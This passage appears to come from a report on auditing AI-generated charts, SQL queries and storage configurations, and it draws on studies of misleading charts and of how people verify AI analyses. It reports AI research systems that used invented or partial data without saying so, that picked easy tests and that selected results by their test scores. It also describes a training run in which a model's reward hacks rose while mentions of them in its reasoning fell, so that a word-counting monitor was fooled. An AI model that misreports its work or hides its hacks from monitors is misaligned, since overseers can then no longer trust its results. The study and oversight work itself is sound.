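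Terraform can detect some drift. It keeps a record of what it created, and `plan` normally fetches the current settings from the provider and lists any differences. An organisation can run it every night and raise an alarm if the list isn't empty. This only works with access to the live account. TerraProbe's plans used made-up credentials and never contacted a provider, so they could check a repair but not find drift. Even a live plan misses anything that Terraform doesn't manage, such as a second bucket that someone created by hand. An auditor needs a list of everything in the account to find resources like that.

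There is little evidence on how well AI systems detect drift. Alsaid and colleagues mention a system of cooperating agents that detected 96.8% of drift, but in controlled scenarios.

The same file can also produce different results under different software versions. In the benchmark by Vargas and colleagues, Terraform chose the version of its AWS plug-in separately for each file. Most files got version 6.44.0, but 14% got 5.100.0. Several models wrote settings that newer versions no longer accept, so a file could be valid one month and invalid the next. Recording the plug-in's version in a lock file prevents this.

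The people and files that an access policy refers to can change while the policy stays the same. The proof about the home-sales policy holds no matter who belongs to the records team. If a manager adds the whole marketing department to that team, everyone in marketing can read the confidential files, and the solver will still report no breach. An auditor therefore has to review the team's membership and the files' labels as well as the policy.

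When a system has drifted from its configuration file, a person has to find out why the setting changed before deciding whether to correct the system or the file. Running `apply` restores the file's settings, which would close the bucket that the administrator left open. But it would also reopen a bucket that someone had closed by hand during an emergency without updating the file.

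## Deception that a specification does not show

A chart of home sales can start its axis at zero, pass a linter, match its data and look the same when an auditor redraws it, but still leave readers with a false belief. The fault is in something the checks don't test, such as the data file, the choice of what to plot or the sentence above the bars. "Deception" here means the effect on the reader, whether or not anyone intended it. The table below sorts such cases by where the deception lies.

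| Where the deception lies | Example | Evidence that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Data selected or altered before the specification uses them | The sales file leaves out a district where sales collapsed | The full register of sales |
| One analysis chosen from many | An AI system groups sales in 20 ways and charts the only grouping that rose after an advertising campaign | A log of all 20 attempts |
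| A title or caption that claims more than the chart shows | "Campaign lifts home sales" above a correct chart of rising sales | Sales in similar regions that had no campaign |
| A faithful answer to a different question | Someone asks whether homes became more affordable and gets a chart of how many were sold | The original request |
| Text too long or obscure to review | One line in a 3,000-line script drops some of the sales | The number of rows left after each step |

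Counting rows is an easy way to detect missing data. The register in the home-sales example holds 15,509 + 16,303 = 31,812 sales. If the totals in a chart add up to 30,950, then 862 sales are missing, and the auditor can ask which ones. The count works whether someone trimmed the file or a line in the script dropped the rows, and the auditor doesn't have to read all 3,000 lines of the script. It can't detect altered prices or dates, so the auditor also has to compare a sample of records with the register.

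A chosen analysis leaves no such gap. Suppose that the advertising campaign had no effect, and that each of the 20 groupings has a 5% chance of showing "significant" growth by luck. If the groupings are independent, the probability that at least one shows growth is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a system tries 20 groupings and reports only the most successful one, its code is the same as if it had planned that analysis from the start and run nothing else. But the result is much weaker evidence, and the number of attempts appears nowhere in the specification, the data or the environment.

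To tell whether an AI system answered a different question from the one it was asked, the auditor needs the original wording of the request, because the system's own summary may contain the same substitution as the chart. If the system read "affordable" as "selling well", its summary will probably describe a request for sales figures, and the chart will match the summary.

An AI system can write a wrong caption even when it has seen the correct chart. On bluffbench, models described the trend they expected instead of the one they had plotted. People also attach unsupported claims to correct charts, and there is better evidence on how often people do this than on how often AI systems do.

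### Misleading posts with sound charts

Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, studied charts about COVID-19 on Twitter. They collected 2.2 billion posts about the pandemic from May 2020 to September 2021, then used sampling, two classifiers and manual review to find 9,958 English-language posts with relevant charts. They labelled each post for seven kinds of design fault, such as a truncated axis or two vertical axes, and for reasoning errors. They counted a post as misleading if it used the chart to argue for an opinion and the argument contained a significant error.

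By that definition 1,291 posts were misleading. Only 11% of them had a chart that broke a design rule, so 89% broke none. Among posts without reasoning errors, 13% broke a rule, so design faults were no more common in the misleading posts than in the others. The errors were mostly in what people concluded from the charts:

| Error | Posts | Share of misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring a cause from the chart | 691 | 54% |
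| Cherry-picking data or dates | 575 | 45% |
| Judging the figures against an arbitrary threshold | 453 | 35% |
| Ignoring real problems with the data, or alleging false ones | 145 | 11% |
| Ignoring a statistical point, such as the size of the groups | 105 | 8% |
| Misrepresenting a scientific study | 26 | 2% |
| Misreading the chart | 10 | 1% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can contain several errors.

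One post compared American case numbers in July and August 2020, before vaccines, with the same weeks of 2021. Cases were higher in 2021, and the author suggested that vaccination had failed. These weeks left out the sharp fall in cases during the first half of 2021, when the vaccination campaign was getting under way, which a longer series would have shown.

Another post used a chart from a report by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The chart correctly showed that most people infected in a Massachusetts outbreak were vaccinated, and the post's author concluded that vaccinated people were "super-spreaders". But the chart did not show how many people in the area were vaccinated. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people where 900 are vaccinated, if 5% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated catch the disease, there are 45 vaccinated cases and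 20 unvaccinated ones. The vaccinated make up 69% of cases, although their risk is a quarter of that of the unvaccinated. The report's text included this caveat, but people shared the chart without the text.

More than half of the charts in posts that argued for an opinion were screenshots from reputable sources, such as governments and news outlets. An auditor could have checked the original specification and data for such a chart, found no errors in either, and learned nothing about the claim made in the post's text.

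The 89% comes from posts about one subject on one platform, and a single researcher labelled the full set, so it is not an estimate for charts in general, and still less for charts made by AI systems. The study also did not count a post as misleading if it described a chart with a truncated axis correctly, even if other people glanced at the chart and got the wrong idea. The study therefore doesn't show that design faults are harmless, and tests of human readers on CALVI and CHARTOM show that such faults can mislead readers.

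Lisnic and colleagues contrast their figures with an earlier survey of 1,143 charts that people had tagged as misleading. In that survey, 57% of the charts had faults of design or perception, and only 7% were faithfully plotted charts with a misleading message. Much of the difference probably comes from how each team found its charts. People report the faults they can see, so collections of bad charts contain many with truncated axes and few that omit a relevant comparison. Linters and benchmarks built from those collections have the same bias.

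Even people who study charts disagree about which ones deceive. Four annotators rated 400 of the posts for deceptiveness, and their agreement score was 0.24, below the usual minimum of 0.67 for relying on such ratings. The annotators noticed different features, disagreed about the importance of design rules and brought their own views of the pandemic. The team therefore based its definition on errors in the text of each post.

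### Models as judges of the same posts

In *True (VIS) Lies* (April 2026), Blasilli and Angelini tested 16 multimodal models on 2,336 posts from this collection, half of them labelled misleading. Fifteen of the models were open-weight, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-5.4. For each post, the models received the chart and its caption and had to decide whether the chart was misleading.

The main measure was the correlation between a model's classifications and the labels, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.23, with GPT-5.4 the highest. Most models flagged far too many posts as misleading. Gemma 3 flagged 99.7% of the posts. GPT-5.4 caught 86% of the misleading posts, but it also flagged about two-thirds of the others, so only 56% of the posts it flagged were misleading.

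Such a reviewer would do even worse on an ordinary stream of posts. About 24% of posts in the full collection carried one of these labels. At the same error rates, GPT-5.4 would flag about 205 of the 238 misleading posts in every 1,000, and also about 508 of the other 762.

The labels make the task harder because Blasilli and Angelini counted a post as misleading if it had either a reasoning error or a design fault, which is broader than the original definition. Of the 2,373 such posts in the full collection, 1,291 have reasoning errors. The other 1,082 have only a design fault, and many of those have neutral captions. A model that accepted a harmless chart with two vertical axes would therefore lose credit. The prompt may also have encouraged false alarms, since it mentioned that the chart might contain distortions or manipulations. GPT-5.4 is also no longer OpenAI's best model.

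In their explanations, the models criticized misleading and ordinary posts in such similar terms that an analysis of the wording could not distinguish the two groups. Most models blamed the selection of data, whatever the labelled fault was. That criticism applies to any chart, because every chart leaves something out. The models could not judge whether an omission mattered because they did not have the omitted data.

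### AI systems that run and write up their own research

An *AI scientist system* carries out a research project by itself, from the idea through the code and experiments to the finished paper. The paper is the artifact, and the code is part of the specification behind it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of failure. They invented a task so that neither system could rely on remembered results. The systems had to develop a method for sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

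*Choosing easy tests.* The team offered each system 20 datasets at five levels of difficulty, with random names and in random order, and asked it to pick four. When the prompt listed the best previous score on each dataset, The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest level 47% of the time, compared with 18% when the prompt listed no scores. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

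To check whether the systems let test data leak into training, the team secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. An honest method could then score no more than about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. Neither system had, but The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up new data in five of its 20 runs, and in four of those it reported accuracy of 97% or more. Agent Laboratory used partial or invented data in two of its 20 runs, and neither run's paper disclosed it.

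*Misusing measures of success.* The team defined two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to strings with many shapes and the other to strings with many colours. It then corrupted the test labels so that one measure would look worse. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on the order of the measures in the prompt. When the shape measure came first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, whether or not it gave the better score. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both, but in 30% to 60% of runs, depending on the condition, it replaced them with measures of its own.

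*Selecting results after seeing the test scores.* This was the clearest failure, and both systems had it.

### Selection by test results

A machine-learning project normally divides its data into three parts. It fits a model to the training data, uses the validation data to choose between versions, and runs the chosen version once on the test data to estimate how well it will do on new cases. If the project instead chooses the version with the best test score, that estimate is too high because the score is partly due to chance.

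Suppose 20 models guess at random on 100 yes-or-no test questions. Each will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of 5, and the best of the 20 will typically get about 59. A researcher who reports only the best result will claim 59% accuracy for a method that does no better than a coin flip. A larger test reduces the problem. With 10,000 questions, the best of the 20 would typically score about 51%.

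Luo and colleagues tested for this by taking five candidate results from each of 20 projects and ranking them from best to worst. At first the ranking was the same on training, validation and test scores. The team then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept making the same choices. These are the shares of 200 trials in which each system chose each candidate:

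| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the test scores were reversed, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in almost half the trials. It had never chosen that candidate before. Because only the test scores changed, the experiment is convincing evidence that they influence the selection, but it does not measure how much they inflate the results in a typical paper. With test sets of 10,000 cases, as in this experiment, luck alone would inflate the results only slightly.

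### What logs add to the final code

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could detect the four failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every project twice, first from the finished paper alone and then also with the code and the logs of each experiment the system had run. Both times the prompt explained what to look for.

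| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults found, with logs and code | Sound projects flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test results | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 78% | 30% |

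With only the paper, the auditor did about as well as random guessing. This isn't surprising when the deception is choosing what to report by test results, because a paper that reports one experiment reads the same whether there were 19 others or none.

The final code has the same limitation, because it reproduces the best result and contains no trace of the discarded versions. A log of the guessing models would list all 20 scores, so the auditor could see that the paper's 59% was the highest of them. The final code usually does reveal leaked test data, because it still contains the line that mixes test cases into the training data. The study can't confirm that logs are needed to detect the first problem and code is enough to detect the second, because the auditor always received both.

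The team also inserted some of the faults into existing projects by hand and changed the logs to match, because leaked test data and misused measures were rare or absent in the systems' own work. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. But a current model would probably find more faults than Gemini 2.5 Flash did.

The false alarms would be a serious burden. If 100 of 1,000 projects were faulty, an auditor with these overall rates would catch 78 of them but also flag 270 of the 900 sound ones, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be wrong. Its findings would be useful for deciding which projects a person should examine, but not for rejecting papers automatically.

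Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. The same requirement would suit a company that commissions charts or analyses from an AI system, if the log is complete. An experiment run outside the logged environment leaves no entry, and an AI system that writes its own log can omit things, so the software that executes the experiments should write the log. When no log exists, an auditor can still run the reported method on new test data. The model that scored 59% by luck would then score about 50%.

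### Optimising against a check

Suppose a developer trains a model to write charts and gives it a reward of 1 whenever a linter reports nothing. An honest chart and a misleading chart whose fault the linter doesn't cover both get a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the honest one. If users also rate the charts and prefer impressive results, training will favour the misleading one.

Similar pressure arises without any training when a system retries until it passes a check. If the check misses 5% of misleading charts and the system produces a new misleading chart after each failure, the probability that one gets through within 20 independent attempts is again 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The real figure depends on how the attempts differ. The Terraform repairs that silenced a scanner while leaving the danger in place also came from asking a model to make a warning disappear.

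Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem. The shortcuts were *reward hacks*, ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

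A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused them to drop in the original run. But it was a small run and was not used for any production model.

This evidence applies to charts, queries and configurations only by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a model can carry out a plan that it left out of its written reasoning, whereas a renderer can't apply a filter that is missing from the chart's specification. Training against a linter is therefore more likely to push faults into what the specification doesn't settle, such as the choice of data, the number of earlier analyses and the claims in the caption, than to make the specification a false account of the chart.

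A developer can test for this with a second check, such as human review of a random sample, that is kept out of both training and the retry loop. If the linter's warnings fall but the reviewers find as many misleading charts as before, the model has learned to satisfy the linter. Models may also be cheating less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would reduce the number of misleading results, but a check with a blind spot would still miss the ones that remain.

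### Error and intent

None of these studies shows that an AI system intended to deceive anyone. When Agent Laboratory invented a dataset, the reason recorded in its log was faster training or prototyping. The paper still misled its readers because it did not mention the substitution. Google's figures show that training changed what the model wrote about its hacks, which could happen even if the model had no plan to hide them.

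Intent is just as hard to establish for people. Lisnic and colleagues could not tell whether the author of a misleading post was trying to fool others or had been fooled. Blasilli and Angelini list nine possible causes of a misleading chart, five of them intentional, such as selective reporting, and four unintentional, such as inexperience or a lack of space. A truncated axis could have either kind of cause. Blasilli and Angelini asked models and 11 experts to rate these causes, but nobody knew the true motives, so the ratings measure only how far the models agree with the experts. On a separate gallery of 130 deceptive charts, models rated deliberate deception much higher once the prompt stated that the chart was misleading, although the prompt added no information about the chart's author.

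Experiments can get closer to an answer by changing which choice makes the results look better, as the test with two measures of accuracy did. If Agent Laboratory had been choosing the flattering measure, its choice should have changed when the corrupted labels made the other one look better. With the shape measure listed first, the system's choice never changed. With the colour measure first, the system reported both measures in all ten runs in which the colour measure looked better, but left out the colour measure in three of the ten runs in which it looked worse. Three runs in ten could easily be chance, and the team found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but many more runs of the same design could settle the question.

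The reader of a misleading chart needs the same correction whether the cause was carelessness or deception, but the cause matters more for what the overseer does next. Careless errors should make some results look better and others worse, and they should become rarer once someone points them out. If the errors consistently favour the system's own results, or appear in new places whenever someone adds a check, the overseer has reason to distrust the system's other work too, even without knowing whether it meant to deceive.

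## How people check AI-generated analyses

An overseer can notice a filter in a chart's code only by reading the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) examines how often people do this through a survey of researchers who program. Each described one recent task they had done with an AI tool and how they decided that the result was acceptable. The team collected 527 accounts in July and August 2025 and could classify 506 of them. The respondents had a median of six years' programming experience. Nearly all came from the United States, and most came from universities.

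In 56 of the 100 accounts of making or changing a chart, the person checked the result by looking at the graph. Some compared its points with their data. Others checked less closely, and one wrote that the work was "literally visually validated". A glance at the graph is a reasonable check if the task was to thicken a line, but it won't reveal that the code dropped some rows before plotting.

These are the checks that people mentioned across all kinds of task, with some accounts mentioning several:

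| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected output other than a chart | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a chart | 16.2% |
| Relied on intuition or knowledge of the subject | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI tool to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran a set of automated tests | 2.8% |
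| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Calculated by hand | 1.2% |
| Compared the output with another AI tool's | 0.4% |

The true figures are probably higher, because the team counted only checks that people mentioned, and many answers were short. Most respondents also used chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than agents that run and test code themselves, so habits may have changed since.

People's confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to which checks they reported, or how many. It was more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool and in their own ability to do the task. An overseer who asks an analyst "Are you sure?" therefore learns little about what the analyst checked. O'Brien and colleagues suggest asking whether a check brings in independent evidence. A hand calculation or a colleague's review does, but running the AI's code and looking at the output does not.

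### From first suspicion to confirmed error

In an earlier study, *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched people check analyses instead of asking them about it afterwards. They gave 22 analysts at a software company answers written by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The analysts could see the AI's explanation, its code, the original data, and tables of the intermediate and final results. The team recorded 52 *verification workflows*, each covering one person's check of one analysis. In 39 of these workflows, the analysis contained an error.

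The team distinguished checking the procedure ("What did the AI do?") from checking the data ("Does the data make sense?"). People started with the procedure in 41 of the 52 workflows. They suspected a problem on 31 occasions, and on 17 of these they then examined mainly the data.

One workflow concerned a table of flight bookings. The question was which city had the most incoming flights, and how many of those flights each airline had with one week left until departure. An analyst with ten years' experience, but only moderate comfort with programming, checked the answer as follows:

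1. The analyst read the AI's explanation and noticed that it filtered the data in the wrong order. The order matters because the busiest city overall may not be the busiest among bookings made a week ahead.
2. The analyst then followed the procedure more closely, with the data tables alongside, and saw that the code might not group rows by flight code. Without that grouping, a flight with 30 booking rows would count as 30 flights.
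3. The analyst opened the table of results and confirmed the error.

Another analyst doubted the same answer because 2,800 flights seemed like a lot for one day, and then examined the procedure. But a software engineer who was very comfortable with code compared the explanation and code with the data and accepted the answer.

On a different task, the AI had counted returned units instead of distinct returned products. An analyst worked out the expected result from the AI's explanation and code, then approved the actual result because it matched. The expected result contained the same mistake, so the comparison could only show that the AI had done what it described.

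The study is good evidence of how people move between code and results, but it doesn't show how often they catch errors at work. The training exercise contained a deliberate error, which alerted participants to look for others. They were also checking unfamiliar data, and none of the tasks involved judging a chart.

Specialists who know their data may check an AI's analysis by returning to that data. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists using Claude Science, an AI agent from Anthropic, to analyze their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to judge the agent's work, but its 75 visualizations were all static, and four biologists opened their data or results in a separate image viewer. One wanted to see the actual cells and their markers rather than the agent's plots.

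### What people inspect in a query

Checking a query is harder when its answer is a single number, because there is less to look at. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave 20 people who knew SQL the same 12 questions from the BIRD benchmark. Half wrote their own queries, and the other half used a tool based on GPT-4o, now an old model, which wrote queries they could read, edit and run.

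The AI group took 31% less time per question but got 46% of the answers right, compared with 64% for the other group. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from 39 points worse to 2 points better. One person's tool timed out on 11 questions, and without that session the AI group's accuracy is 50%. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour. Errors in BIRD's reference queries are less of a concern here, because the researchers audited all 12 queries and corrected one.

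Usable audio from 11 participants showed what they inspected. Those writing queries by hand generally explored the tables first. The AI tool suggested which tables to use, and two of the four AI users with usable audio checked column names mainly after the query appeared.

More than half of the AI group's wrong answers came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One task was to count the authors named Adam. Four of the ten people in the AI group submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21.

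People who wrote their own queries made similar mistakes, and 26 of their 43 wrong answers also looked plausible. Expressions of satisfaction did not reliably indicate a correct answer in either group. Confusion was a better clue. People in the AI group got 31% of answers right when they said they were confused and 67% when they didn't, although these figures come from only four people.

In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) set a harder task. They gave 16 people, from beginners to experts, up to four queries each, told them that each query was wrong, and allowed 20 minutes to fix it. Participants could use ChatGPT on all but one query. Some queries were *recursive*, meaning that they repeatedly use their own results, as when tracing a chain of managers.

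Thirteen participants traced a corrected query clause by clause, and 13 ran one and looked at the output. Only five ran parts of the query to see intermediate results, and three checked individual rows against the requirements. Participants spent most of their time understanding the task and the faulty query, a median of 5.5 minutes, compared with 1.3 minutes each for fixing and verifying. In five of the 59 attempts, four of them on recursive queries, participants never started on a fix. In another 12, they worked on a fix but never verified one. Nine of those 12 ended when participants ran out of time or gave up, and the other three ended with an unverified answer being submitted.

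With ChatGPT, participants finished 32 of 43 attempts, and 23 of the finished queries were correct. Without it, they finished 5 of 16, and 1 of those was correct. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because each person had only one task without ChatGPT.

GPT-5.4 did better alone, correctly fixing the same queries 90% to 100% of the time. The time limit explains part of the gap, and some participants wanted hints rather than solutions. People also left necessary information out of their prompts. Of 60 prompts about SQL, 33 included neither the task's requirements nor a description of the tables. Without the requirements, a model can flag a suspicious clause but can't check whether the query answers the right question.

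### Skill, volume and fluent code

Lack of skill makes checking harder, but people can sometimes work around it. One of the analysts Gu and colleagues observed had never used Python, and checked the AI's steps by working out how to do the same job in SQL. Others who couldn't follow the code relied on the AI's explanation. Skilled people can also miss errors, as the software engineer did when accepting the faulty flight count.

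Long code also discourages reading. One researcher in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues said they read less as code grew longer and more complicated, and resorted to "just running the code and seeing what happens". Agents make this worse because they can take many steps before anyone looks. Eight of the ten biologists had difficulty following what Claude Science was doing while it worked.

In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineer Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that reviewing code lacks a safeguard that writing it has. A programmer who doesn't understand a system will usually fail to change it successfully, but a reviewer can approve a change without understanding it. People also tend to overestimate how well they can explain how things work, from can openers to nuclear power plants. Language models worsen the problem because they produce likely-looking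 text, so even their faulty code tends to look right.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged whether AI-written assertions were correct. An *assertion* is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result, in a form a computer can check. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions as correct but only 49% of the incorrect ones as incorrect, and they were similarly confident in both cases.

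In one of the paper's examples, a program should answer "yes" if any two numbers in a list are closer together than some limit. The AI-written assertion contains the condition `if i != j`, where `i` and `j are the numbers themselves, not their positions in the list. If the list contains 2.0 twice, the assertion skips that pair and can reject the correct answer. Someone reading quickly could miss the error because programmers often use the same condition with positions to avoid comparing an item with itself.

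The experiment didn't include errors written by people, so it can't show that AI-written errors are harder to spot. The hand-written queries for the BIRD questions also contained many mistakes that their authors missed. There is therefore stronger evidence that people approve faulty code than that fluent AI writing causes them to.

### Explanations, diagrams and intermediate tables

One remedy is to have software explain a query step by step in ordinary language. But if a language model writes the explanation, someone has to check that too. For the query that returned 39 authors, an accurate explanation would be "count the authors whose name contains Adam". A model might instead write "count the authors named Adam", which repeats the question and hides the fault.

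Kaufman and colleagues tested for this danger by attaching comments of varying quality to the assertions. Overall, comments didn't help programmers judge the assertions. Those who saw inaccurate or incomplete comments did worse than those who saw accurate ones, and were more confident than those who saw none. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger experiment, with 308 participants, in which explanations made people rely more on an AI system's answers to factual questions, whether the answers were right or wrong. Links to sources and visible contradictions within an explanation both reduced reliance on wrong answers.

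Studies that measure only trust can make explanations look more useful than they are. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), fuller explanations increased 34 participants' trust in an AI reviewer, but the study didn't test whether the explanations helped anyone notice bad advice.

A program that applies fixed rules to a query can explain it more dependably than a language model can. *Text-to-SQL Domain Adaptation via Human-LLM Collaborative Data Annotation* (2025) describes SQLsynth, which does this and links each step of the explanation to the part of the query it describes. Such a tool has no access to what the user meant, so it can't adjust the explanation to fit the question. The reader still has to notice the difference between "contains Adam" and "named Adam". SQLsynth uses a language model when the rules don't cover a query, so the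 unusual queries that most need explaining may get less dependable explanations.

Tests of these tools have had mixed results. Ipeirotis and Zheng describe a study by Ning and colleagues that compared three aids for correcting AI-written SQL (step-by-step explanations, a diagram and a dialogue) with editing the query directly. None made people significantly faster or more accurate overall, although participants liked the explanations best. In another study, people completed 85% of tasks correctly with SQLucid, which combines explanations with highlighting and direct editing, compared with 67% and 56% for two older tools. That study didn't compare SQLucid with plain editing, so the two results don't conflict.

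Diagrams show which tables a query uses and how it joins and filters them. In a test of QueryVis, a system that draws such diagrams, people interpreted queries about 20% faster from diagrams than from SQL text. The evidence that they also made fewer errors was weaker. A diagram could expose an unnecessary join, but it would help little with the Adam query, whose only fault is the text it searches for.

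Intermediate tables are more useful there. A list of the 39 matching authors would show several people called Adams, which the total conceals. The database produces the list by running the query, so the list can't misdescribe what the query matched. But readers need to know that the list was made this way. Some analysts in the study by Gu and colleagues distrusted the tables and summaries because they couldn't tell how the software had made them. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) also suggests that people who can't program may judge an analysis more reliably from something other than prose, and mentions helper columns in spreadsheets.

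When the tables are too long to read, a person can run the query on a few invented rows for which they already know the correct result. One researcher in the 2025 survey tested data-handling code this way, with two small mock files. For the Adam query, three authors would be enough: Adam Smith, Douglas Adams and Jane Austen. The count should be one, but the faulty query returns two. The test catches this error only if someone thinks to include a name like Adams. If the auditor has a second query for the same question, a program could find such a row automatically by searching for a database on which the two queries return different results.

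## Choosing what to inspect

Every check takes time, and none covers the whole chain from the request to the reader. Six questions can help an overseer decide which check to start with and which to add.

1. Does the specification determine the artifact? If an auditor can redraw a chart from its saved files, a fault in the text is also a fault in the chart. If not, the text is only a claim about how someone made the chart, and the auditor should start with the artifact.
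2. Is the language simple enough to analyse? A linter or solver can give definite answers about many properties of a Vega-Lite chart or a Cedar policy. For a Python script, the auditor can ask for a version in a simpler language, or run the script and inspect the result.
3. Does the feared fault lie in the specification, the data, the appearance or the reader's inference? A fault in the data calls for a fuller record to compare with, and a fault in appearance calls for the rendered image. If the worry is what readers will conclude, someone has to compare the title and caption with the evidence.
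4. Does harm begin on rendering? If it does, the most important checks have to come first. If it doesn't, rendering is a cheap way to look for faults.
5. Can the reviewer read the specification? Someone who doesn't know SQL can still check a query's answer on a few invented rows.
6. Is the author merely fallible, or possibly deceptive? A fallible author can run the checks and correct its own work. If the author may be deceptive, the overseer needs evidence that the author doesn't control, such as the original records. The overseer should also keep at least one check private, because, as *Is this chart lying to me?* warns, people can use a detector to craft misleading charts that evade it.

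An overseer can treat an author as possibly deceptive, even without proof of bad intent, if the author gains from a particular result. An AI system gains in this way if its training rewarded impressive charts.

The answers differ for a chart in a policy briefing, a query about revenue and a setting that makes stored files public:

| Question | Briefing chart | Revenue query | Storage setting |
|---|---|---|---|
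| Does the specification determine the artifact? | Yes, if the auditor can redraw it | Yes, for the database as it stands that day | Only until someone changes the live system |
| Is the language simple enough? | Vega-Lite is, Python isn't | For some queries | Yes |
| Where is the feared fault? | The reader's inference | The query | The specification, if the files are private |
| Does harm begin on rendering? | No | No, if the query only reads data | Yes, once the bucket holds files |
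| Can the reviewer read it? | Often not | Often not | An engineer can |
| What is the author like? | Possibly deceptive | Fallible | Fallible |

### A chart in a policy briefing

Suppose an AI system's briefing for a housing minister includes the home-sales chart, titled "Campaign lifts home sales", with its axis starting at 15,000. The overseer should inspect the specification first, because a linter finds the truncated axis almost at once and the axis is easy to correct.

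Correcting the axis doesn't change the title. In the collection of COVID-19 posts, most misleading posts had charts that broke no design rule, so the overseer should next compare the title with the data. The chart covers two years and includes no region without a campaign, so it can't establish that the campaign raised sales. The overseer should also check that the bars add up to the 31,812 sales in the register. Seto and colleagues suggest using language models' skill at reading charts to find where a chart contradicts its data.

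Finally, a colleague who hasn't seen the request can look at the printed page and write down its message. If the colleague writes that sales soared, the page gives the wrong impression of a 5.1% rise.

These checks don't cover errors in the register itself. They also don't show whether the system tried other years or groupings first, unless the overseer has a log of its analyses. The chart may mislead people later if someone copies it into a presentation without the surrounding text.

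### A revenue query

A director asks for a firm's revenue in 2016, and an AI system writes this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(i.amount) AS revenue
FROM invoices i
JOIN payments p ON p.invoice_id = i.id
WHERE i.year = 2016;
```

The overseer should start with the query, because a wrong total can look plausible. If nobody available can read SQL, the overseer can have someone run the query on three invented invoices:

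| Invoice | Amount | Payments | Counts as revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | Two instalments | Yes |
| B | $500 | One | Yes |
| C | $300 | One, later refunded | No |

The answer should be $1,500. The join produces two rows for invoice A, one for each instalment, so the query returns 1,000 + 1,000 + 500 + 300 = $2,800. Of the extra $1,300, $1,000 comes from double counting and $300 from the refund.

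The overseer should then check the query against the finance department's definition of revenue, which must specify whether a sale counts when the firm sends the invoice or when the customer pays. Comparing the total with separately kept accounts also helps. If the accounting software copies its figures from the same database, agreement is only weak evidence that the total is right.

These checks don't cover sales that nobody entered in either record, or the possibility that the director really wanted to know the firm's profit. An auditor would have to inspect a query that changes or deletes rows before running it, because running it can do immediate harm. Running the AI system's queries from a read-only account removes that risk.

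### A public storage setting

Setting `public_read: true` exposes files as soon as someone uploads them. Before anyone applies the configuration and the deployment plan, the overseer has to read both and ask the owner of the records whether the public should have access, because a scanner can detect the setting but can't determine whether it's appropriate.

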